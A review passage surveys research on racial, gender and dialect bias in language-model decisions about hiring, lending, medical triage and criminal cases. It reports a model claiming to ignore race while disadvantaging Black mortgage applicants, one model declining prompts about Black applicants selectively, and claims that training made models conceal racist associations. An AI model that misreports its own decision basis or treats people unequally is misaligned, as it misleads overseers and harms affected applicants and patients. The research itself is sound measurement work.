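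*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes two earlier audits with still different results. In one, which used more than 360,000 résumés, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. A test that averages over men and women could miss both effects. Wang and colleagues looked for such a combined effect of race and gender and found none, but they used explicit labels instead of names.

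In the other audit, White names won 85% of comparisons. That study tested embedding models, which convert texts to numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how a chat model would answer a question. Even older findings may partly reflect small samples. The University of Washington (2024), which produced the embedding study, noted that previous work on ChatGPT had used as little as one résumé or four job listings.

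### One applicant at a time, or two together

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested 22 models in both formats. Language models wrote the CVs and job descriptions for 70 professions. In the side-by-side test, a model saw two different CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and explained which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so each CV appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

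The models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 favoured women significantly. Adding a line stating the candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When neutral labels replaced the names, and men and women received each label equally often, the preference disappeared. The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, since the models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time.

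Rozado also had the models rate the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men, and the difference was not significant for any individual model. One likely reason is that two good CVs may both get an 8, but a model that has to choose between them can use the name to break the tie.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, January 2026) found even smaller effects of names when a model scored candidates one at a time. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, combined skills, fees, experience, ratings and other features into 10,800 invented profiles of web developers and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Malt used, rated each candidate's chance of being hired from 0 to 10. The researchers deliberately gave it no fairness instruction. On average, a European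 woman's name raised the score by 0.002 and an Arabic man's name raised it by 0.001, while having too little experience lowered it by 2.25.

The averages hide small differences in how the model judged each group. If everything else matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name put a candidate at a disadvantage of 0.026 points. Too little experience hurt an Arabic man by 0.071 points less than it hurt a European man, while having no track record on the site hurt him by 0.068 points more. Across every combination of features, these differences add up to nearly zero.

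Hoffmann and colleagues report that names and other demographic features carried more weight when the model ranked three profiles together than when it scored one alone. This is consistent with Rozado's results but adds little to them, because the paper gives only the relative size of each weight, not its direction, and the ranking prompt it prints is the same as the one for scoring a single profile.

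Models can show a preference even when they score résumés one at a time. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. Résumés scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names, and the preference was significant in four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. Karvonen and Marks also had models judge candidates one at a time, and found some of the largest gaps once the model had to be selective. How close the decision is may therefore matter more than how many résumés are in the prompt.

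A model may also treat applicants differently without favouring any group. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, varying only the applicants' names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the sentence assessing the applicant's suitability sometimes changed considerably, and no group consistently benefited. All the averages above would show no bias in this case, though an applicant could still lose an interview because of the change.

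### Stereotype, inference or overcorrection

The simplest explanation is that models learned stereotypes from their training text about who does which job. This can explain why their preference for women varies between professions, but not why it almost never favours men. Rozado found that models favoured women more in professions that already had more women, with a correlation of 0.48 between the share of women in a profession and the share of women the models chose. But the models chose women more often in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters was not significant.

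Other results don't show the pattern. In Wang and colleagues' data, base models' preference for women rose with women's share of the occupation, but tuned models' preference did not clearly do so. Hoffmann and colleagues found the opposite of what a job stereotype predicts. Gemini marked women down for writing search-optimised web content, a field in which women are the majority on the site, but not for web development, where about 90% of freelancers have men's names.

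Stereotypes may persist inside a model without affecting its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for an internal signal of expertise, using a hiring task with 111 résumés. It reports that signals that influence hiring differed between demographic groups even where hiring rates did not.

A model may instead infer different levels of ability from the same credentials, depending on who holds them. Economists call this statistical discrimination. For example, an employer who believes that women face more obstacles might take a woman's good record as evidence of more talent than the same record would show in a man. Wang and colleagues found that higher skills improved the chances of women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than those of other candidates.

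Missing information had the reverse effect. When a résumé had no work history, which also hid the candidate's skills, the coefficient for being a woman fell from 0.136 to 0.096 and the one for disability fell from −0.072 to −0.121. The change for Black candidates was too small to distinguish from chance. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that the model holds a belief about ability, because a model trained to reward successful women would produce the same higher return on skills.

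According to the overcorrection explanation, developers trained models so hard against discrimination that the models now discriminate in the other direction. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may be "overcompensating" when an answer risks looking biased, and Hoffstedde and colleagues mention training on human feedback as a possible cause. Overcorrection would explain why models from so many developers lean the same way, as well as a contrast that neither of the other explanations predicts.

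In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of decisions about something desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in 48.7% of decisions about something undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction. If the models simply considered women more capable, they should have spared women from layoffs about as often as they promoted them.

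The salary results are harder to reconcile with overcorrection. In separate prompts, Gerszberg and colleagues asked what salary to offer each candidate. Most of the models offered women less than men, although they were more willing to hire women. The difference averaged under 3 cents on the dollar across industries. Perhaps training covers hiring more thoroughly than salaries, but nobody has checked this for these models.

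Wang and colleagues could examine training data only for Olmo-3, whose developer publishes it. They looked at 110,295 conversations meant to teach the model safe behaviour. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, slightly less often than gender (5.8%) and race (5.1%). But conversations arguing for equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. Inside the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, tuning also shifted the effect of "female" and "Black" towards selection, and by the last layer it had shifted the effect of "disabled" slightly away from it. We would expect this pattern if overcorrection depended on how often the training conversations defend a group. But with only three groups and one developer's data, the match could be a coincidence.

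## Recommending mortgages and emergency care

None of the main résumé studies asked the models whether they would discriminate, but Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked about mortgages in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. In March 2024, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it used objective criteria to evaluate loan applications and did "not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". When they then gave it applications to evaluate, it recommended rejecting Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances, and recommended charging Black applicants more, according to their results as revised in August 2025.

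The researchers took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 records that US lenders disclose by law. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned each application a score of 640, 715 or 790 and labelled the applicant Black or white. This made six versions of each application. Every prompt listed twelve facts, including the income, the loan amount, the state and the race, and asked for two numbers: 1 or 0 for approval, and an interest rate between 3% and 10%. To separate the effect of race from the effect of the credit score, they fitted the regression

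y = β₁·CreditScore + β₂·Black + φ + u

Here y is the model's recommendation, Black is 1 if the application is labeled Black and 0 otherwise, and u is the error. φ accounts for everything specific to one real application, such as the income, so β₂ compares versions of the same application. The estimate was −0.085, or 8.5 percentage points fewer approvals for Black applicants. Raising the credit score by one standard deviation (61 points) increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-4 Turbo, the label "Black" therefore had the same effect as lowering the credit score by about 120 points (0.085 / 0.043 × 61).

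Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all from 2023 and early 2024. On average, Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but approval results varied widely. GPT-4 and the larger Llama 3 model showed no significant gap in approvals, and the smaller Llama 3 approved everyone.

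Claude 3 Opus's approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. It also answered only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about white applicants. When it could explain its response, it often declined on the grounds that the application mentioned race, but it hardly ever did so when the applicant was white.

### Names, cities and "use no bias"

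A line reading "Race: Black" in a list of underwriting facts may suggest that the lender wants the model to consider race. The researchers therefore replaced the line with other cues. In one experiment they used names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. In another they gave the applicant's city, using the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results, with both gaps in percentage points.

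| Prompt | Fewer approvals for Black applicants | Higher interest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race stated, average credit score | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Race stated, low credit score (654) | 13.3 | 0.47 |
| Name only | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City only | not significant | 0.06 |
| Race stated, with "use no bias" | none | 0.14 |

On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate for a Black applicant with a low score would cost about $35,700 over thirty years. The effects of names and cities are much smaller, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that these cues could suggest things other than race, such as wealth. A bank is unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, so the smaller figures better indicate what would happen in practice.

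The last row comes from adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. The approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. It's odd that either reminder helped, since the model had already said it ignored personal characteristics. Perhaps the original question and the reminders made discrimination the topic, whereas the ordinary loan prompt did not. However, much longer reminders failed in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests once the prompt included company details.

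The direction of the bias also differs from that in most recent résumé tests, in which models tended to favour Black applicants. Stating race openly cannot explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues also did so in their hiring study. The task or the age of the models could explain it.

### Did the higher rates reflect higher risk?

A lender might charge one group more because its members repay less reliably. To check for such a difference, Bowen and colleagues matched another 1,000 loans to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. These records include real credit scores and show which borrowers later fell behind on payments. Black and white borrowers fell behind at statistically indistinguishable rates.

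Real lenders charged Black borrowers 0.15 points more on average, but this difference largely disappeared after adjusting for credit risk. Without the borrower's race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's gap also shrank after this adjustment, from 0.30 points to an insignificant 0.055. When the prompt disclosed race, the gap was 0.68 points, and a significant part of it remained after the adjustment.

Bowen and colleagues conclude that the extra charge would not maximise a lender's profit. The evidence on repayment is weaker than the evidence on the model's recommendations, because lenders had already approved all 1,000 borrowers and a sample of this size could miss a modest difference in late payments. But the model had the borrowers' credit scores and still recommended the extra charge, so the risk visible in the application does not explain it.

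### Race inside the model

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that an instruction such as "use no bias" masks the bias without removing it, because they found race deeply embedded in the internal workings of the models they examined. They gave five open models from 2024 the details of 197 simulated applicants and changed only the race. They assumed that the models' training would discourage bias, and they did not rely on the models' direct answers.

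With full financial details in the prompt, all five models charged Black applicants more, by between 0.05 and 0.32 percentage points. For four of them, the gap was larger than the 0.065 points that an earlier study found among human lenders after similar adjustments. Command R charged Black applicants 0.23 points more when the prompt included the full application, but 0.97 points less when it included only a credit score.

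Cook and Kazinnik also replaced the race label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young. The gaps were then between 0.01 and 0.16 points. Almost all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Mormon church, so the cues differ in religion as well as race.

Their remedy is to adjust the model's internal state to counteract the influence of race. This adjustment reduced the gaps by a third on average and by 70% at best. The simple instruction did at least as well with GPT-4 Turbo, though the models were different. An internal correction may still be more robust to changes in the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring.

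The mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* started with a model that seemed fair. Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 matched pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.27% of the applications under White names and 27.13% under Black names. It made different decisions in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. This is strong evidence that it approved the two groups at nearly equal rates, because a gap as large as the 1.3 points GPT-4 Turbo showed for names would very probably have been visible.

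Inside the model, however, the two kinds of name produced increasingly different states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference between the states for Black and White names at each layer. The size of this difference grew from near zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. To find out whether it could affect decisions, they added it back while the model was processing an application:

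h′ = h + d·α·μ

where h is the internal state, μ is the average difference, d is +1 or −1 for the direction, and α is the strength. They applied this to 32 applications under White names that the model had approved. Pushing the middle layers towards the Black average at a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing rejected applications under Black names towards the White average produced hardly any approvals.

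The experiment shows that equal decisions can coexist with information that could make them unequal, but it does not show that Gemma secretly disfavours Black applicants. The average difference is only about 1% of the size of the internal state, so at a strength of 40 the researchers changed the state by roughly 40%, far more than any name does. Qwen2.5 also made equal decisions, but the intervention mostly affected applications under Black names. In Llama 3.1, it produced no reliable reversals. Tripathy and Buckmann also made Gemma discriminate by using hostile prompts and light retraining.

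The researchers did not ask Gemma about its attitudes, but when they told it to deny mortgages to Black applicants, it refused. Its refusal is consistent with its ordinary decisions, so this experiment gives no evidence of a gap between what Gemma says and what it chooses.

### The same emergency, a different patient

The largest study of this kind in medicine, by Omar and others, was published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and made more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models were more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients, and more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models also recommended urgent care,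 invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

An earlier, smaller version of the study gives a better idea of how large the differences are. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) used 500 cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each case had 23 versions that stated an identity for the patient and a control version that did not. The models decided whether the case was urgent, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

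The differences in urgency were small. Across all models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an urgent rating than the control. For mental health assessment, the significant increases for homeless, gay, bisexual and transgender patients ranged from 2.5 to 32 points.

Part of the mental health effect may come from mentioning sexual orientation at all. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models changed their answer to recommend a mental health assessment for some versions of this patient, including the gay, bisexual, transgender and heterosexual ones. The same happened with the heterosexual patient in three of the other four examples in the paper. A doctor would not normally record sexual orientation in a note about a back injury, so a model may treat the detail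 as relevant because it is there.

Comparing gay with heterosexual patients avoids this problem, because both versions mention orientation. Omar and colleagues report that LGBTQIA+ patients still received more referrals than heterosexual ones, so the hint cannot explain the whole effect.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten models given 100 invented cases of digestive complaints. Compared with control patients, whose identity was not stated, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. If a model referred 20% of control patients, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27%. The two studies share several researchers and much of their method, including the type of control and the use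 of cases written by a language model, so the second does not confirm the first fully independently.

### Unequal or just inconsistent

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, added invented names to real records from a Boston emergency department. They asked five models to rate each patient's urgency on a five-level scale before and after swapping the patient's gender. The rating changed in 9.9% of 9,346 matched pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super.

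Nemotron changed its ratings most often, but the changes went in both directions and slightly disadvantaged men overall. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent about 2.15 times as often as it did the man, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 1.34 times as often. The remaining two models treated men and women about equally.

Removing the name, age and gender cut the share of changed ratings for Gemini from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% that changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. This 0.4% is the noise floor, the rate at which a model's answers change when the patient's details do not. Studies that count changed answers need to measure this rate, because otherwise researchers may mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how much answers varied between runs in their earlier study. Random variation is unlikely to explain the large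 mental health effects in that study, which consistently affected the same groups, but it is a more serious concern for differences of one or two points.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) found little evidence of bias. The researchers presented 17 models with patients in pain, varied race and sex through labels or names, and compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Six passed a less strict correction within a single model and prompt type, and all six favoured Black patients.

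Random variation in the models' decisions was often high. One small model, Ministral 3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17% of repeats of an identical prompt, and in 19% when the patient's identity was changed.

On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 10. The opioid results were less precise and do not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often the models offered the drug. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Llama 3.2 3B gave the White man the high opioid dose in 93% of its responses, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 6%.

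The result applies only to race and sex in pain treatment, so it does not contradict Omar and colleagues' findings on homelessness or sexual orientation. It is evidence against assuming that models reproduce every human disparity, since doctors in the United States undertreat pain in minority patients. Young and Matthews also cite a preregistered study in which names alone made no reliable difference in lending or triage.

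### When a patient's identity is relevant

US lenders may not use race in their decisions, even if it is predictive. Medicine has no equally simple rule, because a patient's sex or age can change which diseases are likely, and having no home to recover in can be a reason to stay in hospital. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore objects only to changes in diagnosis or treatment that the clinical evidence doesn't justify. A matched pair can't establish whether a change is justified because, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out, it shows that a demographic detail changed the diagnosis, but not why.

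Researchers can choose cases in which identity should make no difference. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese models on 19 cases that it describes as having little or no connection with the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income or insurance. The coughs and sore throats among them suit this purpose well, but chest pain is a more doubtful choice because men and women of the same age have different risks of heart disease.

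Doctors can also judge whether a recommendation was necessary. Two physicians reviewed the cases in which most of Omar and colleagues' models had added a mental health assessment, and found no clinical reason for one. Omar and colleagues accept that higher rates of depression among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people might explain part of the increase, but they consider the increase too large to be justified. A group's higher risk is also a weak reason to assess the mental health of one member who has come in with a back injury.

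Cases with known answers are a better test, because a relevant detail should make a model more accurate. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 such cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none when the models reasoned step by step. Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In Young and Matthews's triage study, it increased the share of changed ratings in four of five models and made all five agree less with the human ratings.

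That study also shows that a model can look fair when its ratings are compared with outcomes and still treat matched patients differently. Among patients with the same urgency rating from DeepSeek, the hospital had admitted men and women at similar rates. But changing a patient's stated sex from male to female lowered the rating more often than it raised it. Both findings can be true because the first compares groups of different patients and the second compares two versions of the same patient.

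Even when group membership is relevant to a diagnosis, a model may have the wrong figures. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 patient descriptions for 18 diseases and compared the patients' racial makeup with US statistics. Both models typically overstated the share of Black patients, by a median of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. A model that uses such figures to adjust a diagnosis is following a stereotype, even if the disease is more common in one group.

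### What the models said about their patients

Omar and colleagues did question one model, GPT-4o, in their earlier study. They selected 40 cases in which it had recommended a mental health assessment for a patient with a stated identity but not for the control, and asked it about each decision. In 30 cases it cited the patient's identity, often explaining that LGBTQIA+ or homeless people are more vulnerable and that doctors overlook their mental health needs. When challenged, it withdrew 20 of these 30 recommendations and 4 of the 10 for which it had not cited identity.

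GPT-4o's account of these 30 decisions matches what it did, so they show unequal treatment that the model did not deny. But the questions came after the decisions, so its answers are weak evidence of what caused the decisions. GPT-4o may also have withdrawn some recommendations only because it was challenged. Levartovsky and colleagues and both studies by Young and Matthews measured only recommendations. None of these clinical studies asked a model beforehand whether a person's identity would affect its advice, as Bowen and colleagues did with mortgages.

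## Judging jobs and criminal cases from a person's dialect

Most of the tests so far signalled a person's group with a name or a label. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used neither in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, later published in *Nature*. They varied only the dialect, asking models to judge the writers of short texts in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and of the same texts in Standard American English.

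The method, matched guise probing, adapts a technique that linguists have used since 1960, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,019 tweets in African American English that already had standard translations. One writer complains that bad dreams "be feelin too real", which the translation turns into "feel too real". The researchers put each text into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The score of an adjective x is

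q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [p(x | African American English) / p(x | Standard American English)]

where the sum runs over the n pairs of texts. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The score measures a relative change, so a high value doesn't mean that the model would actually describe the writer as lazy.

The researchers also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which preserve the topics people really write about. The main results combine the paired and unpaired tweets.

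### Traits with and without a stated race

For comparison, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the quoted text with a race, as in "People who are black tend to be", and scored the same adjectives for "black" against "white". The table gives the five highest-scoring adjectives and the five that people in the United States chose most often in surveys about African Americans.

| Source | Race stated | Dialect only |
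| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | – |
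| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | – |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two of the twelve models trained with human feedback, show the sharpest contrast between responses to a stated race and responses to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which lacked that training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5 when the prompt stated a race. For dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. They conclude that the training taught the model to conceal its racism. A single pair of models is weak evidence for this, and the training may not have covered dialect.

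The paper describes the dialect-based stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, including those from 1933. This comparison is loose because the survey participants described a group, while the models described the writer of a particular tweet.

When a model completes "People who are black tend to be", it comes close to giving a direct answer, although the sentence is about Black people and not the model's own attitude. The researchers used this prompt only for traits. They didn't ask the models whether dialect should affect a job or a verdict, or repeat the job and verdict tasks with the person's race stated. The study therefore measures a gap for traits but doesn't show whether one exists for decisions.

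### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

To test how models match speakers to jobs, the researchers had them complete prompts such as "A person who says '…' is a" with one of 84 occupations. The jobs most associated with Standard American English included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, as well as singer, musician and comedian. An occupation's prestige was about 0.4 points lower on a nine-point scale for each standard deviation increase in its association with African American English.

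That result comes mainly from the older models. For GPT-3.5, the relationship with prestige was weak and not significant. The researchers could not run the analysis on GPT-4 because OpenAI gave access to too few of its probabilities.

The criminal cases contained no evidence about the crime. Each prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime and quoted a tweet as that person's statement. The model then chose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In another version, the prompt stated that the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between "life" and "death" as the sentence.

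| Model | Convicted, African American English | Convicted, Standard | Death, African American English | Death, Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

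Every difference was significant except T5's. The two newest models had the largest gaps in convictions, at 18 and 14.5 percentage points. These gaps are hard to see in the overall figures because most of the model versions were older.

A model may favour one word regardless of the statement, so the researchers divided each outcome's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a statement, and counted the outcome with the higher ratio as the decision. A tweet that raises the probability of "death" from 1% to 2% and leaves that of "life" almost unchanged therefore counts as a death sentence. This means 27.7% is not the rate at which these models would sentence people to death, though the difference between the dialects is meaningful.

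The gaps also depend on which tweets the models were given. With matched pairs, the gap was 8.5 points for convictions and 3.0 for death sentences. With unrelated tweets, it was 2.7 for convictions and 8.5 for death sentences, so a good part of the overall gap in death sentences may come from what people wrote about.

### What dialect signals besides race

This is a strong form of the probe because the prompt never names the group. Training a model to speak well of Black people would not obviously change how it responds to a tweet about bad dreams. But a dialect can also suggest schooling, class, region or an informal setting, and some of the translations change the text's formality, offensiveness or even meaning. "Cus" becomes "because", and in one published example a form of the n-word becomes "guy". In another, "finna", which means "about to", becomes "finally going to".

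In several controls, Hofmann and colleagues measured stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. It was positive for each of eight dialect features, even when tested in short phrases with only one feature, such as "she be drinking" instead of "she's usually drinking". "Finna" had a strength of 0.070, while "fixin to", a Southern phrase with the same meaning, had 0.033. The error "he am going", which doesn't belong to any similar dialect, had no effect.

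The researchers randomly garbled the standard tweets to test whether models respond negatively to any departure from the standard. Garbled text had a strength of 0.048, compared with 0.097 for African American English, even though the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict. In a separate set of stories, Appalachian English had about half the strength of African American English, and Indian English had no significant effect.

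The models reacted to African American English in particular, but perhaps half of the effect also appears with other non-standard text. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since random errors sometimes reproduce features of African American English, and Appalachian English shares some of them. They tested garbled text and other dialects only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and only for the traits these models assigned to speakers, so applying the results to GPT-4's verdicts is an extrapolation.

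None of these controls isolates formality. The unrelated tweets are weak evidence against it as the explanation, because the standard ones also contain swearing, "lol" and missing punctuation, and the models still judged their writers more favourably. The link with singers and comedians is also easier to explain by a racial stereotype than by a dislike of casual writing. Education is harder to rule out, because the models were more likely to assign a low IQ to writers of African American English, and a model that associates the dialect with little schooling could choose lower-status jobs for them without inferring their race.

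### When the prompt names the dialect

Hofmann and colleagues' contrast suggests that naming a group suppresses bias. Two later studies found that naming a dialect can increase it.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 matched pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, either alone or next to its translation. The researchers measured bias with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Rating the tweets side by side generally increased the bias, and raised DeepSeek-V3's average d by 52%.

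The researchers then added a line stating which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side evaluation, this label increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. But when the models rated tweets one at a time, the label reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The paper's summary that explicit labels make the bias worse is therefore too broad.

The models in this study also rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them. In single evaluation, where the model sees one tweet at a time, the largest differences were for "articulation", "incoherence" and "unsophistication", which describe writing at least as much as character. There was almost no difference for "determination", which can hardly describe a sentence. At least in single evaluation, this pattern fits a judgement about style better than one about a person.

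*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) has the better test of labels, because its models made decisions about people. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, and paired them with translations into standard German. Encyclopedia articles are less casual than tweets, so formality is less of a problem. In a version of Bai and colleagues' workshop task, ten models assigned two writers to roles such as psychiatrist and farmworker. Some prompts included a sample of each person's writing, and others gave only a description such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

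On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education stereotype when given writing samples. It gave the dialect writer the role requiring less education in about 95% of decisions. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 when given only the label. Across all ten models and six stereotypes, the label and the writing sample had significantly different effects in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 88% of those. Forcing the models to choose inflates scores in both conditions.

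These results don't contradict the table of adjectives, because the labels differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a race, whereas the later studies named a way of speaking. Developers train models extensively not to disparage Black people, but probably do much less to stop them disparaging Bavarians. The German study also found strong bias but little sign that it was hidden, because the models made the stereotyped choice when the prompt explicitly identified the dialect speaker. Neither that study nor the one by Kondapally and colleagues asked the models for their opinion of dialect speakers.

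Even for race, naming the group doesn't reliably suppress bias. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo disadvantaged Black applicants more when the application stated their race than when it gave only a name. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that some models describe Black people favourably when asked about their traits but judge writers of African American English unfavourably.

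### Nigerian English and the effect of prestige

African American English differs from the standard in both racial association and prestige, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of race and prestige. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) therefore added two varieties from Nigeria. Nigerian Standard English is used in schools and institutions, while many people dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as broken English. Ten open models read 260 sentences in all four varieties and scored adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers didn't state anyone's race or ask the models for their views.

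Negative adjectives were more likely for African American English (by 0.154 on the logarithmic scale) and Nigerian Pidgin (by 0.123) than for Standard American English, and less likely for Nigerian Standard English (by 0.167). Both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, so hostility to Nigerians cannot explain the difference between them. The stereotypes still varied with the speaker's origin. Among adjectives for neighbours, "shady" rose most in likelihood for African American English and "foreign" rose most for Pidgin.

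The Pidgin result is weaker than it looks because positive adjectives also became more likely. In descriptions of a roommate, "loud" rose by 0.349 and "quiet" by 0.327. Subtracting the rise in positive adjectives from the rise in negative ones leaves a net penalty of 0.083 for tenants and only 0.023 for neighbours. Abdullah and Orji suggest that the models have difficulty processing Pidgin. For African American English, by contrast, negative adjectives became more likely and positive ones less likely in all three settings.

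All these effects are small. When the researchers replaced the sentences with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the scores shifted nearly as much as they did for dialect. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. The models predicted Nigerian Standard English more easily than the American standard, so what looks like an effect of prestige could partly be an effect of tidy, formal prose.

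### Criminal cases with stated attributes

Some legal studies avoid the ambiguity of dialect by stating the defendant's attributes directly. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) took 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or household registration, or the judge's age. The study excluded cases where the detail could legitimately matter, as a defendant's occupation could in a bribery trial. Models then set a prison term for each version, and a regression compared the terms given to versions of the same case.

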